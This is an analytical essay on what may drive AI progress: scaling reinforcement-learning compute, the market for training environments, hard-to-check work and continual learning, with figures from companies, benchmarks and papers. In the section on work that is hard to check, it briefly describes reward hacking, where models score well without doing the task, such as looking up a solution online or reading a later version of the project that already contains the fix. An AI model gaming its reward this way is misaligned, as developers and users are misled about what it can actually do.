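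xAI's chart came only two months after the forecast. A second case is Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), published in February by a company that makes AI programming tools. Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pre-trained model, and its post-training used more compute than the pre-training of the base. Performance on the company's own set of real programming problems kept rising, most of all on the hard ones.

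Cursor went further with Composer 2.5 later in the year. It reports that 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and RL on top of an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That figure includes training other than RL. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the previous version first went through more pre-training on code. Cursor is training a successor with ten times more total compute, so Composer 2.5 was well short of the largest run a company could afford.

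OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable figures. Ord estimated in February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, that RL compute could still grow about 10x before it matched pre-training. He allowed for another 10x after that because OpenAI had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could pre-train a model with ten times the usual compute. Epoch AI's forecast therefore seems right for at least two companies and roughly right, or somewhat early, for the leaders.

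Little public evidence suggests that the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute has fallen. Kourabi and Patel (2026), industry analysts writing in January, attributed major recent gains to growing RL compute. Cursor's curve was still climbing, and so was the one Meta published for Muse Spark in April. But these curves don't refute Ord, who assumes that each tenfold increase will keep bringing the same gain and predicts that the increases will come less often and cost far more.

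By Ord's estimates, the slowdown could be large. At the pace between o1 and o3, RL compute would grow a thousandfold in a year and contribute about ten months of progress. At 4x a year, it would contribute about two months, or about four with twice the slope. In the same discussion thread, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026", so strong results in 2026 do not contradict his forecast. He also warned that tests that ignore cost might miss the slowdown, because companies can keep raising scores by spending more on inference.

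The leading companies may be able to increase their compute faster than 4x for a while. Epoch AI reports that they use only a minority of the world's AI computers, and they can increase their share as their revenue rises. Within a few years, though, their compute growth could depend more directly on how quickly the world builds new AI computers.

They would also be unlikely to spend all of that growth on RL. Rush reports that better pre-training improved Composer 2's later RL performance, as it did in the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues. The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget in the chess experiments, but a theoretical analysis, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), finds that this share rises at first and then falls, because training on worked solutions can become the better use of extra money. The 5.5-fold jump in cost applies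 only if a company scales RL alone.

### Better results at the same answer length

A clearly larger gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, with answer length held fixed, would suggest that RL had overcome these limits. To measure this, a developer would train one base model with increasing amounts of RL and test every version with the same token limit. The limit has to cover all the tokens used on a problem, since a system can also raise its score by making many attempts in parallel and choosing the best. If a new recipe doubled the best existing recipe's gain per tenfold increase across a hundredfold range of compute, Ord's estimate would fall by several factors of ten.

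Outsiders can only approximate this test by comparing successive models at equal token counts. On Ord's reading, a tenfold increase in RL meant that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same performance. A tenfold reduction in tokens from the same increase in RL would be well above that pattern. The FrontierMath result looks like such a case, since the tokens needed for the same accuracy fell almost ninefold in eight months. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much more RL GPT-5.2 received than o4-mini, and the two models may differ greatly in size.

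False alarms are likely because companies can reduce token use without making RL more productive. Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, and Epoch AI says this trend does not seem to come from RL. A drop in token use is therefore convincing evidence about RL only if the developer also reports that the base model stayed the same.

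## The supply of training environments

More RL compute helps only if the model has suitable tasks to practise on. Training environments were in short supply in 2025 because they are harder to scale up than chips: somebody has to build and test each one and make sure that a model can't cheat in it. That year, the founders of Mechanize predicted that a much larger and more varied supply would cause a jump in general ability. Greenblatt, answering a similar claim the same year, argued against expecting such a jump because the supply had been improving for some time and the existing trend already depended on it.

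### The prediction of a GPT-3 moment

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares present RL with language models before 2020, when developers pre-trained a model on general text and fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than the specialised models, mainly because it was much larger. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that agents are still at the earlier stage because companies train them in only a few environments and their skills break down elsewhere. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

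Mechanize sells its environments to leading AI companies, so it gains if those companies believe the prediction. That is a reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, which according to the essay trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need 50,000 hours, or just under six years without a break. An RL run that matched a leading model's pre-training compute would use about 1,000 times as much compute as DeepSeek's RL stage. If runs of that size make as many attempts at each task as DeepSeek did, they will need 1,000 times as much task material, or about 6,000 years of human work. Because nobody knows how often future runs will reuse a task, Barnett and colleagues give only a rough figure, on the order of 10,000 years.

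The starting figure looks too high. DeepSeek's published settings allow for at most about 333,000 questions, which would lower the estimate from about 6,000 years to about 3,200. The estimate also uses continuous years of 8,760 hours. In working years of 2,000 hours, 6,000 years becomes about 26,000. The essay compares its total with the roughly 10,000 years of effort behind a large product such as the game *GTA V*. If those are working years, the tasks would take as much effort as two to three such products.

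Neither correction changes the order of magnitude. A larger problem is that a total in years doesn't measure variety. The same 6,000 years could be 630 million five-minute mathematics problems or 6.6 million tasks that each take a working day. The essay offers no evidence on how much variety an agent needs before it generalises broadly, or that any such threshold exists. Thousands of extra puzzle environments added little in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, and Kokotajlo's forecast from a similar comparison between XLand and GPT had already failed.

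### Rebuilding existing software

Nobody could write thousands of years' worth of tasks by hand. Pre-training avoided this problem because the internet already contained the text, and Barnett and colleagues propose to use existing software in the same way. In replication training, a developer gives the model a detailed specification of a program and asks it to write its own version. Tests compare the new program's behaviour with the original's, and the model earns a reward when they match. Small command-line tools for encryption would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games.

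Copying a 10,000-line program exactly would exercise several skills that agents lacked in 2025: following long instructions precisely, finding their own earlier mistakes, and working for the equivalent of weeks without stopping when the result only looks finished.

Mechanize's *Introducing GBA Eval* describes one such task, in which an agent has to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. According to Epoch AI, some of the tests replay fixed sequences of button presses and compare the resulting video frames with those of an established emulator. In CodeSOTA's June 2026 list of ten models, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 53%, and four models scored 1% or less. An emulator that partly works earns partial credit, so a model could start learning from this task long before it could reproduce the console exactly.

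However, Mechanize presents the emulator as an example of careful grading for a single task. Software is abundant, but good tests still take a lot of engineering, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledged in their original essay. They also note that programmers seldom need an exact copy of an existing program. They expect agents to remain weak at high-level management and at planning outside software even if the method works.

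### Greenblatt's reply

In his Redwood Research essay of September 2025, Greenblatt agreed that better environments would drive a substantial part of progress over the next year or two. But he thought they had already done so in late 2024 and 2025, so more improvement of the same kind would only continue the trend.

OpenAI's record supports Greenblatt's premise. Kourabi and Patel believe that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, and that 18 months of OpenAI's progress therefore came from post-training and more RL. If so, RL and the tasks it requires were already a large part of the trend when Greenblatt wrote.

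He considers the objection that companies started working seriously on environments only recently, so past progress would not yet include the benefit. He answers that the extra staff and money must come from other projects, which were probably almost as useful. Companies regularly move effort to whatever looks most promising, and the trend already includes the gains from doing so. Progress would rise above the trend only if environments were a much better investment than the projects they displaced, and he saw little public evidence of that.

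One commenter on the Redwood Research essay suggested that the benefit might be delayed because companies might not do RL well until 2026 or 2027. The commenter compared this to the time companies took to match OpenAI's early chatbots, which was about a year and a half for Anthropic and more than two years for Google. A delay seems most plausible for companies that were behind. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training for Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used less than 5% as much compute as its pre-training. When such a company catches up, its own models improve quickly, but the best available model may not.

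Greenblatt gave a more specific answer to the objection that AI will soon build its own environments. He guessed that engineers need a few days to make a high-quality new class of environment. To do most of this work alone, an AI system would therefore need at least an 80% success rate on tasks that take people 24 hours, which he expected in about three years, around 2028. He also expected large gains from AI assistance before then, so he saw no reason to expect a sudden threshold. His answer would be weaker if agents reached this level much sooner.

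Some people argued instead that companies had botched their training runs and would leap ahead once they fixed the mistakes. Greenblatt thinks companies will keep making such mistakes, because they get only one or a few attempts at their largest scale, often on new hardware, and by the time a run of that size works well they are already preparing a bigger one. He also doubts that fixing the mistakes could be worth more than a 4x gain in effective compute, because a company that wasted more than three quarters of the compute in a large run could do better by running at a quarter of the scale until it had solved the problems.

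Greenblatt's general argument is a good default, but it could be used to dismiss almost any advance. Another commenter compared it to the claim that a stock price already reflects all available information, but doubted that the comparison holds for companies that are short of people and of chances to test ideas. The argument is strongest if each new environment adds skill roughly independently of the others. It is weaker against Mechanize's claim that enough variety makes every environment more valuable, because the trend would not yet include that effect. Greenblatt thinks such a breakthrough is possible but unlikely.

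### How much to spend on one task

He used company budgets to estimate how large the supply could become. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic around $6 billion, so a twentieth of a large company's budget could easily provide $1 billion for environments. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000, or 100,000 at $10,000.

Greenblatt prices an hour of a decent software engineer's time at $100, so $1 billion pays for 10 million hours of work. Mechanize's 6,000 years of tasks come to 53 million hours. To produce that many on this budget, engineers would have to create more than five hours of tasks for each hour they work. They would struggle to do that by writing every task by hand, but might manage it by making similar tasks in batches or reusing programs that other people took years to write.

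How much a company should pay for a training task depends on how much compute it will use to train on that task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that one rollout will soon take 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4, each rollout would cost $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would cost $2,400. Spending that much on compute for a badly made $100 task would be wasteful, so they predicted that companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

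Greenblatt had assumed $0.10 to $1 per rollout and 100 to 1,000 rollouts, for a total of $10 to $1,000. When a reader named jsd pointed him to Mechanize's figures, he replied that many training tasks are smaller and that public prices can easily be three times what a company pays for its own compute. The table shows the effect of these two differences, using the 100,000 tokens that Mechanize gave as typical for advanced tasks in August 2025.

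| Assumptions | Cost per rollout | Cost of 64 rollouts in each of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens at $15 per million | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| 500,000 tokens at $5 per million | $2.50 | $800 |
| 100,000 tokens at $5 per million | $0.50 | $160 |

The last row falls within Greenblatt's range, so the disagreement is mostly about prices and the length of a typical task. Erdil and colleagues also attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published group size is 16. With 16 rollouts, every figure in the last column would be a quarter as large.

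The two sides also disagree about spending on tasks relative to compute. Mechanize expected companies to spend similar amounts on each task and on the compute for it. Greenblatt expected them to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can buy more chips through an established industry but can't expand the production of good tasks as quickly.

### The market in 2026

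Early evidence on prices is closer to Greenblatt's view. For an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI companies and environment startups. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. These prices are higher than that of a cheap contractor task, but mostly below the few thousand dollars Mechanize had forecast for August 2026.

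They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. For comparison, they give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The ratio of about one to twenty suggests that environments still cost much less than compute, but it is only a rough guide because the figures are for different companies and research computing includes more than RL.

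A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. At that price, three hundred would cost $6 million, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000, but it may support hundreds of tasks.

By January 2026 more than 35 companies had been founded to sell environments, most with fewer than 20 employees. Larger companies then began to buy them. In July Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, announced that it would acquire Deeptune, which had raised $43 million in March (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*). Demand also comes from Chinese developers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500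 million a year with American data companies, though environments are only part of that.

In August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) described talks for Google to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. A month later, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing *Business Insider*, reported that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, reportedly with more than a dozen engineers. The deal suggests that Google values this expertise highly, but it is weak evidence for a general jump because Google was also trying to catch up in AI programming.

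Neither side seems to have abandoned its position. Mechanize's website still listed the GPT-3 essay in 2026, and Greenblatt does not appear to have publicly revised his argument about environments.

The leading American companies do not appear to publish how many environments they use. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Even if each took a person a full working day, they would total less than 23 continuous years, or about 0.4% of Mechanize's 6,000. DeepSeek used other tasks too, but the gap is so large that the prediction remains largely untested.

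Tasks also become less useful as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at first. At 2%, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing a success. One interviewee said that a developer might discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Better models need harder tasks, so developers spend part of each year's budget replacing tasks that have become too easy. This fits Greenblatt's view that companies need better environments just to stay on trend.

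Mechanize's prediction depends more on the number of different kinds of environment than on the number of tasks. Training on copies of a thousand shopping sites may teach an agent little about accounting software. The range is growing, as Barber and Denain found demand spreading from mathematics and code to office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records. But Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that companies still pay for copies of individual programs, including Salesforce and Excel. They would have less reason to buy these copies if agents could already transfer their skills easily to unfamiliar software. A clear sign of the predicted jump would be agents that master new programs about as well as the ones they practised on, followed by a fall in demand for copies of particular programs.

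### Environments built by AI

*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) points out that a typical agent benchmark has between a few dozen and a few hundred handwritten tasks, enough to test a model but far too few to train one. AI systems already help to supply more tasks, especially in programming.

Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process called SWE-rebench, which starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. Filters remove changes that lack a clear description of the problem or do not add or alter any tests. A language model then reads the project's files and works out how to install the software. Finally, a program runs the tests before and after the original programmer's fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and all the failing tests pass afterwards. This leaves 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the initial pool. Another method, SWE-smith,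 gets more tasks from each project by having a language model insert bugs into working code.

People wrote the original software in both cases, so AI is mostly turning existing work into tasks. Generating a whole environment is harder. One researcher told Barber and Denain that developers often use AI to copy websites, producing buggy versions that are useless for training.

Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) prioritizes realism over the number of environments. It rebuilds an application around a database that the researchers control, so the agent can make real changes without harming anyone. A program can then check the stored data instead of judging a screenshot. After each attempt, the system separates the agent's mistakes, which become training data, from defects in the environment. According to *Echoverse*, other recent systems already generate hundreds of environments and thousands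 of checkable tasks. Developers can also combine existing environments. AI Briefs' *Arbor Triples Research Gains; Environments Become the New Scaling Axis* (2026) reports that a method called RACES made 50 environments roughly as useful for training as 300 separate ones, though this comes from a brief newsletter summary.

A more ambitious approach is to let the model decide what to practise. In November 2026 the startup Induction Labs claimed progress on this, according to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*. The company says that its model explored a computer's command line and reached up to five times as many different situations as a system with a fixed strategy. The company then used only this experience to train a second model to simulate the command line, and says that this model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of that skill. These are the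 company's own results, and the test measured how well the model predicts what a computer will do, not how well it completes useful tasks on one. Even if the results hold up, the model would still need goals and a way to check whether it had met them.

The share of environments that AI builds without much human help would be a good early sign of self-generated training, but companies rarely reveal it. The market for human experts is an indirect measure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mercor, whose network of more than five million experts writes tasks and the checks that score them, was in talks in July at a valuation of about $20 billion, twice its value the previous October. Investors evidently expected demand for human-made tasks to continue. If spending on this work fell sharply while agents kept improving across many fields, that would suggest AI had taken over much of it. A fall alone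 would be ambiguous, because companies might have moved the work in-house, as OpenAI has begun to do.

### Work that is hard to check

An environment's usefulness is limited by how well it can check an agent's work. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that models can now learn "almost any task that can be clearly defined and scored". His company sells the tasks and scoring, so he has an interest in making this claim, and even his claim excludes the large amount of work that is hard to define or score. For example, unit tests can confirm that a program works, but they usually can't measure how easy its design will be to maintain.

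For such work, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another model applies to the result. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a company that wants its model to make better presentations. A supplier builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write down what makes a good slide deck. According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some startups were trying to automate the writing.

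Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In a programming task, a model may search online for the solution or look at a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important feature of an environment. One founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of testing. This makes it hard to produce more environments quickly without lowering their quality.

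Some work is expensive to check even when the result is clear. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, while a coding agent can make as many attempts for very little. Better environments would not remove this limit, so RL in laboratory science may not be practical until methods can learn from fewer attempts or accurate simulations are available.

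A reliable check for work that people now have to judge would be one of the more important signs of a breakthrough, because RL could then be used on many more kinds of task. Greenblatt thought the advance in checking rumoured at OpenAI in 2025 might help with qualities such as clean code, but guessed that it was worth less than three months of progress in agents' software engineering. To test a new check, a developer could train a model against it for a long time and regularly ask experts who had no part in designing it to rate the results without knowing which version of the model produced them. The check is probably measuring real quality if the experts' ratings rise along with the reward, but if only the reward rises, the model has learned to satisfy the check.

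## Agents that keep learning from experience

Some prominent researchers expect the decisive advance to come from continual learning rather than better training environments. Current language models mostly can't keep learning while they work, because their developers fix the models' parameters (weights) before release. A model that misreads a company's accounts on Monday will probably misread them again on Tuesday unless its input includes a correction.

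### The case for learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known statement of this view. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped found RL as a field. They argue that companies have nearly used up the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries nobody has made. The data an agent gets from its own experience, they say, improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians, generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and became the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

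Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way outside mathematics too. One of their examples is a health assistant that monitors a user through a wearable device for months or years. Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep and activity, because an expert who rates advice in advance can't reward a strategy they undervalue. The user would set a goal such as getting fitter, a neural network would choose and combine measurements to fit it, and the network would be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was later. The assistant would also learn a world model, which predicts the consequences of its actions. It could then compare the likely effects of recommending a gym or a podcast before doing either, and correct the model whenever a prediction turned out wrong.

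The essay presents no new experiments, and AlphaProof supports only part of the argument. A proof checker quickly shows exactly whether a proof is correct, whereas a change in heart rate can take weeks to appear and has many possible causes. An assistant that made one recommendation a week would see 52 outcomes a year from each user, so it would need about 100,000 users to collect as many outcomes in a year as DeepSeek-R1's training run had rollouts. Pooling users' data might teach it what helps people in general, but it would learn little about any one of them. The plan therefore seems to depend on agents that can learn from far less experience, although Silver and Sutton think existing technology is a sufficient basis with the right algorithms.

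In a footnote, they allow an agent to adapt either by changing its weights or by using feedback in its context, the text available to the model as it works. Much of the current disagreement is about whether the weights have to change.

### Oak Lab and the problem of forgetting

Sutton's own plans rely on weights that keep changing. In July 2026 he left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's startup, and founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". According to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

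They base this plan on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent knows is an approximation it has to keep correcting. If they are right, no collection of training environments can be complete, however many a company buys. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, outlines a design in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own learning speed, which the system also learns. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that Oak Lab wants to do this without storing or replaying past data.

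The problem is much harder without stored data. When a network adjusts its weights to learn new material, it can overwrite what its older skills depended on, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies usually avoid this by training a new network on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, but an agent that stores no data can't do that. On the podcast, Sutton still calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method he developed with colleagues at the University of Alberta.

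### How continual backpropagation works

The published experiments on this method mainly address a different problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) links this to changes in the network's units, the simple elements that pass signals through it. During long training, many units stop responding or become too similar to one another. In an earlier version of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), up to a quarter of the units in one network had stopped responding after 800 tasks.

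Ordinary backpropagation starts from small random weights and then repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The random start gives the network a varied stock of units to build on, but nothing renews that variety later. Continual backpropagation makes the same adjustments and also restarts a few of the least useful units throughout training. To find them, it keeps a running score for each unit, called its utility:

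new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of |w|)

h is the unit's current output, and the sum is over the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.3, -0.2 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3. If the output of a unit with a utility of 0.3 drops to zero, its utility falls slowly, reaching about 0.11 after 100 updates, so a short pause won't cause the algorithm to restart a useful unit.

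After each weight update, the algorithm updates every unit's age and utility. It can restart only units above a minimum age, which was 1,000 updates in one experiment. A replacement rate sets how often restarts happen. With 512 units in a layer and a rate of 0.00001, the algorithm restarts about one unit every 200 updates. It picks the eligible unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit therefore has no effect on the network's output at first, and training builds up its outgoing weights if it proves useful. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the minimum age the algorithm would soon pick it again.

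The main test was a long series of tasks, in each of which the network trained on 1,200 images to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model, although the later tasks were no harder. With continual backpropagation, the network showed no such decline over 5,000 tasks.

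Another test increased the number of image classes from 5 to 100, five at a time. By the end, the ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all the classes, while the network with continual backpropagation showed no such loss. In an RL test, a simulated ant-like robot had to learn to walk. With a standard algorithm, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, its performance kept improving for all 50 million steps.

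These are strong results on plasticity, at least for small networks. Part of the benefit doesn't require a new algorithm, though, because the penalty on large weights alone kept the network learning in the image-sorting series. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. In their 2023 experiments, the smallest networks lost the most plasticity, so the problem may be milder in very large ones.

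The evidence on forgetting is much weaker. In the test with 100 classes, Dohare and colleagues kept training the network on the old classes as new ones arrived, so that they could study plasticity separately from forgetting. Restarting only little-used units should do little damage to old skills, but ordinary weight adjustments, which cause forgetting, continue in all the other units. Sutton's proposed solution is still a conjecture about how widely the same ideas apply.

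Storing old data may be a simpler solution to loss of plasticity. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, found that the problem disappeared in several small tasks when they kept past examples and processed them with a transformer, without changing backpropagation. They suspect that the network was learning in context from the stored examples.

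### Notes, long context and retraining

Some people in the industry doubt that continual learning is so hard a problem. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called it "not as difficult as it seems", while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever regard the lack of it as a major obstacle.

Agents can already use past experience without changing their weights, by keeping their history in a long context or by writing notes for later sessions. Notes can help an agent learn from very few attempts. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but an agent that reads an error message can write down what went wrong and avoid it next time.

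AI companies also retrain their models regularly, and a new version can learn from its predecessor's work. If a new version comes out every four months, the average wait between a lesson and the next release is about two months. That may be soon enough for lessons that many users need, such as how a popular program has changed. Retraining is less suitable for what an agent learns about a single customer, which may be confidential and of no use to others.

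*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents learn from their own history. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar product-review database that has cryptic table names and inconsistent price formats. The agent scores higher when it needs fewer exploratory queries, so one that learns the conventions early should do better later. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, and the agent has to discard whatever it learned that is no longer true.

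A strong model could score well without learning anything. To allow for this, the researchers ran each system both with its history and with a fresh start on every question, and calculated a normalised gain:

gain = (score with history - score without) / (maximum score - score without)

A system that scores 0.2 without its history and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%, because it improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. The same model had a gain of 18.2% when it relied on a notepad. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, had a gain of only 8.6% and cost more than any other system. Agents often kept a wrong early conclusion even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

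More capable models did not always learn better either. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from its history than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Models released since then may do better. The results show that current agents make poor use of their experience, but not whether weight updates would solve the problem, since none of the systems changed its weights.

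### Thirteen agents on an island

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) provides more direct evidence that notes can carry skills. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran 13 copies of an agent for 30 hours, each alone on a simulated island. The agents used Claude Opus 4.7 and controlled a body through text commands. The island had platforms of different heights, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no assigned task, but their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. Every hour the researchers reset the island and started a new session. Each agent kept its files between sessions, including a log of events and a file of general knowledge, but its weights never changed.

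The agents built towers, drew pictures with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also ran experiments, and almost all discovered that a hard enough impact from the rock creates extra cubes. Six discovered that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the simulation's designers had not known. The researchers then gave these agents four goals, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 fresh copies whose notes were empty.

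| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire, the island's highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

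If the notes had no effect, a gap as large as 8 against 2 in tower building would appear only about 4% of the time. With only 13 agents in each group, though, chance could explain a small difference.

The researchers also edited the agents' notes to find out what the notes contributed. After they erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average number of towers fell from six to two, the most that the original 12 cubes allow. Its scores on the other goals did not change. Without its notes on the mid-jump throw, another agent took 19 minutes to land a cube on the Spire, compared with 60 seconds before.

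Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent recorded that placing cubes on a tower was unreliable and that it should throw them into position. It built taller towers after the researchers erased this entry. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto platforms, and never reached one during the 30 hours or the tests. But researchers can read and correct notes, which is much harder to do with weights.

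The study does not compare learning through notes with learning through weight updates. All the tests took place on the same island, so they don't show whether experienced agents would learn faster somewhere new. Thirty hours is also a lot of preparation for tasks that last an hour, and fresh copies that had spent those 30 hours practising the four goals might have done better.

It is also unclear how well notes would work over months. The agents' files grew steadily and the agents rarely deleted anything, so an agent that ran for longer would need a good way to choose what to read. Some skills are also hard to put into words. A beginner with an excellent book of chess advice still loses to someone who has practised for years, and notes may likewise be inadequate for tasks that depend on quick judgement.

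### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a promising indicator of learning efficiency because it tests how much experience a system needs to learn something unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

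At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry forward any notes it keeps. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness.

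Better memory accounts for part of the rise. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The models also improved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison of 7.8% for Sol with 99.9% for Astra mixed two harnesses. But with the standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

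With OpenAI's context management, Astra at its highest reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned the rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved the games.

RL training takes an enormous number of attempts, but it may be able to produce an agent that learns from very little experience, since a finished model can learn a new game that way. It is not clear how much of Astra's ability came from RL. Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes, not in computation, and the run that set this record for few actions cost about $17,000.

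The games are also much simpler than most work. ARC Prize stresses that their rules are fixed and deterministic and their goals are definite. An agent in an office, by contrast, may face vague instructions and colleagues who change their minds. A developer could train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. Success on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games would then be weaker evidence about other kinds of work, as it was with XLand. Astra's weights do not change as it plays, so what it learns about a game lasts only as long as its context or notes.

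### Fast learning that lasts

A breakthrough in continual learning would require agents that learn each new skill from less experience and retain it in deployment without losing old skills. Results on ARC-AGI-3 show rapid progress in learning from less experience, at least in games, but the benchmark does not test whether agents retain what they learn.

A more complete test would follow one agent through, for example, 50 varied jobs over several months. After each job, researchers would record how many attempts the agent needed, compare the agent with a fresh copy, and test it again on all earlier jobs. If the agent needed fewer and fewer attempts while its scores on old jobs held steady, it would be learning continually. A simpler sign would be a normalised gain above 50% on Continual Learning Bench, about twice the best result that Asawa and colleagues reported in June.

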